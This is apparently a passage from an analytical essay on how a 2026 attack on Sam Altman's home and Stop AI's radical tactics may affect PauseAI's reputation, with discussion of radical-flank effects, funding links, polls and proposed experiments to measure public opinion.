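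The industry's response was less uniform. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as doomers, although he viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full. Altman wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, but asked everyone to calm the rhetoric. Several people also pointed out to Krishnan that AI executives have warned of catastrophe for years.

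Weiss-Blatt made the most developed case against the pause groups, arguing that apocalyptic claims can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody tells them to be violent. This is plausible, especially since the document police found allegedly mentioned extinction. But the suspect's presence on PauseAI's server is weak evidence for this argument, because people already frightened of AI are likely to seek out groups that discuss it.

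Most attackers can be members of online AI forums even if the forums caused none of the attacks. Suppose a million people are very worried about AI, 800,000 of them have joined a forum about it, and five of the million will attack someone whatever they read. If joining is unrelated to violence, about four of the five attackers will be forum members. To find out whether forums radicalise people, researchers would have to compare members with equally worried people who never joined. They would need the same comparison to test PauseAI's claim that it prevents violence, and they can't answer either question from one suspect.

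Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He cited the Luddites, English textile workers who he said turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns about new machinery. If he is right, discrediting lawful groups could make further attacks more likely.

Duffy found users of X who called the attack "justified", and one who called Moreno-Gama and Mangione "heroes". A handful of posts can't show how common such approval is, because journalists notice the most shocking ones. But hostile commentators can quote them as evidence of what AI's critics really think.

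The posts also came at a time of much wider anger about AI. Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) discusses the attack alongside disputes over data centres and a proposed three-year moratorium on new data centre permits in New York State. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson said a note under his doormat read "No data centers". Police had not announced a suspect or motive.

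The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. A pause group that allies itself with opponents of data centres gains supporters, but its critics could also hold it responsible for the most extreme of them, a risk that advocates of broad coalitions seldom mention.

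### Whether radicals make moderates easier to hear

Some pause activists expect radicals to help them by preparing the public for a calmer version of the same message. Within about a week of the attack, the sociologist Doug McAdam similarly told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderate groups more credible, and that the movement was gaining "visibility and leverage" even as people criticised its radical fringe. He based this on his reading of history rather than on measured effects on any AI group.

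Leicht argued in 2025 that the benefit of a radical flank depends on moderates looking clearly distinct from it, which he thought very unlikely in AI safety. Most people know little about the field, so he expected them to judge it by its most visible members. He pointed to the damage done by the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor, even though that was not mainly a story about AI. He also expected opponents to use shared funding to link protesters to policy organisations. He treated PauseAI as the radical flank and think tanks as the moderates, so his argument is not mainly about Stop AI.

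The funding link he worried about exists. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, which also works with people who would never join a march. A hostile official could use this link to connect PauseAI to more conventional organisations, but PauseAI's connection to Stop AI is through people, not funding. Elmore's account of throwing out Stop AI's founders helps to separate the two groups but also reminds readers that they were once together.

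Whether people confuse the groups also depends on the audience. A congressional aide may know who funds PauseAI and that it obeys the law. People inside AI safety are also unlikely to confuse the groups, since Stop AI protesters have shouted at speakers at an effective altruism conference and at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Most voters have seen none of this and may remember only that a group called Pause AI or Stop AI was in the news, so their confusion is likely to come from the names rather than the funding.

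The next table compares the three kinds of event with the conditions under which radicals have helped moderates in other movements and in experiments.

| Condition | Stop AI's blockades | Alleged threats by its founder | Attack on Altman's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public sees separate groups | Partly: tactics differ, but names are similar | Less likely: the founder had once protested with PauseAI | Unclear: the suspect had posted on both groups' forums |
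| Moderates openly reject the conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A concession would end the trouble | No: the group wants a permanent ban | No | No |
| Coverage explains the demand | Sometimes | Mostly about safety | Mostly about the suspect and who was to blame |

The condition PauseAI meets best is openly rejecting radical action. Moderates who did this gained support in the Austrian experiment, but its participants were comparing two named organisations. Moreno-Gama was not acting for any known organisation, so PauseAI had no radical group to look moderate beside, and commentators could associate him with PauseAI. When Stop AI holds a blockade, the public can at least blame a different group.

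Rejecting violence also can't separate PauseAI from "doomers", because the word refers to people who believe that AI could end humanity. PauseAI believes this, as do many researchers who have never attended a protest. If the findings of the scandal experiments apply here, the attack could worsen opinions of doomers in general while improving the reputation of a particular researcher who seems calm by comparison. PauseAI could be harmed as part of the group or benefit from seeming calmer than the attacker.

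Demanding a pause makes it harder for PauseAI to look moderate. The polls and the animal-rights experiment suggested that an ambitious demand can put people off even when the group making it obeys the law. Some people who share PauseAI's fears think that its placards and slogans already associate it with activists who block roads or attack paintings. In their view, even a lawful pause group is part of the radical flank, and any benefit from the contrast would go to think tanks that ask for safety tests.

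Leverage seems the least likely benefit for pause groups, because nobody could negotiate on behalf of an unknown future attacker, so a deal with PauseAI would not end the threats and attacks. OpenAI responded to the threats of November 2025 by protecting its staff. McAdam may still be right that companies will think harder about public anger, but they could respond with better advertising or more guards.

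Radical action may help pause groups more by drawing attention to them, at least when it is non-violent. When Kaufmyn was in jail, Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* (2026) broadcast a short recording of her and then a much longer interview with Connor Leahy of ControlAI, and the presenters named each group separately. This was close to ideal for letting viewers contrast a protester who had broken the law with a campaigner who briefs legislators. However, Leahy had recently testified to Congress, so the programme might have invited him anyway.

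Kaufmyn talked about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the war in Gaza as well as extinction. That may have made her case more relevant to the programme's left-wing audience, but this approach would be less useful to a pause group that wants Republican support.

### Support and growth after the attack

The polls already described show no obvious collapse in concern about AI, since about as many Americans thought it was moving too quickly in September 2026 as in February. But two different pollsters ran them, and the questions measured worry about the pace of AI, not opinion of PauseAI. Support for a slowdown could stay the same even if many people decided never to join a group campaigning for one.

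PauseAI UK's growth doesn't settle the question either. The attack evidently didn't do enough damage to stop the surge in sign-ups that September, but the group might have grown faster without the attack, or the attack might have made no difference in Britain. In a simple comparison of spring with autumn, the effects of the incidents and resignations behind the surge would hide a modest change in PauseAI's reputation.

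PauseAI and PauseAI US could learn more from a shorter period by comparing their daily sign-ups, cancellations, donations and replies from legislators' offices in the weeks before and after 10 April, when fewer other events were competing for attention. They could make the same comparison around Stop AI's blockades. The figures would still combine the effects of the attack and PauseAI's response to it, but an experiment could separate them.

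Researchers could give people a news report about the attack and randomly vary whether it mentioned the suspect's 34 messages and whether it included PauseAI's condemnation. A comparison group would read about something else. Everyone would then rate PauseAI, Stop AI and AI protesters in general, and say whether they supported a pause. If mentioning the messages lowered PauseAI's rating but the condemnation restored it, that would suggest a quick response is worthwhile. If ratings of all the groups fell together with or without the condemnation, that would support Leicht's view that it is hard for a group to look distinct.
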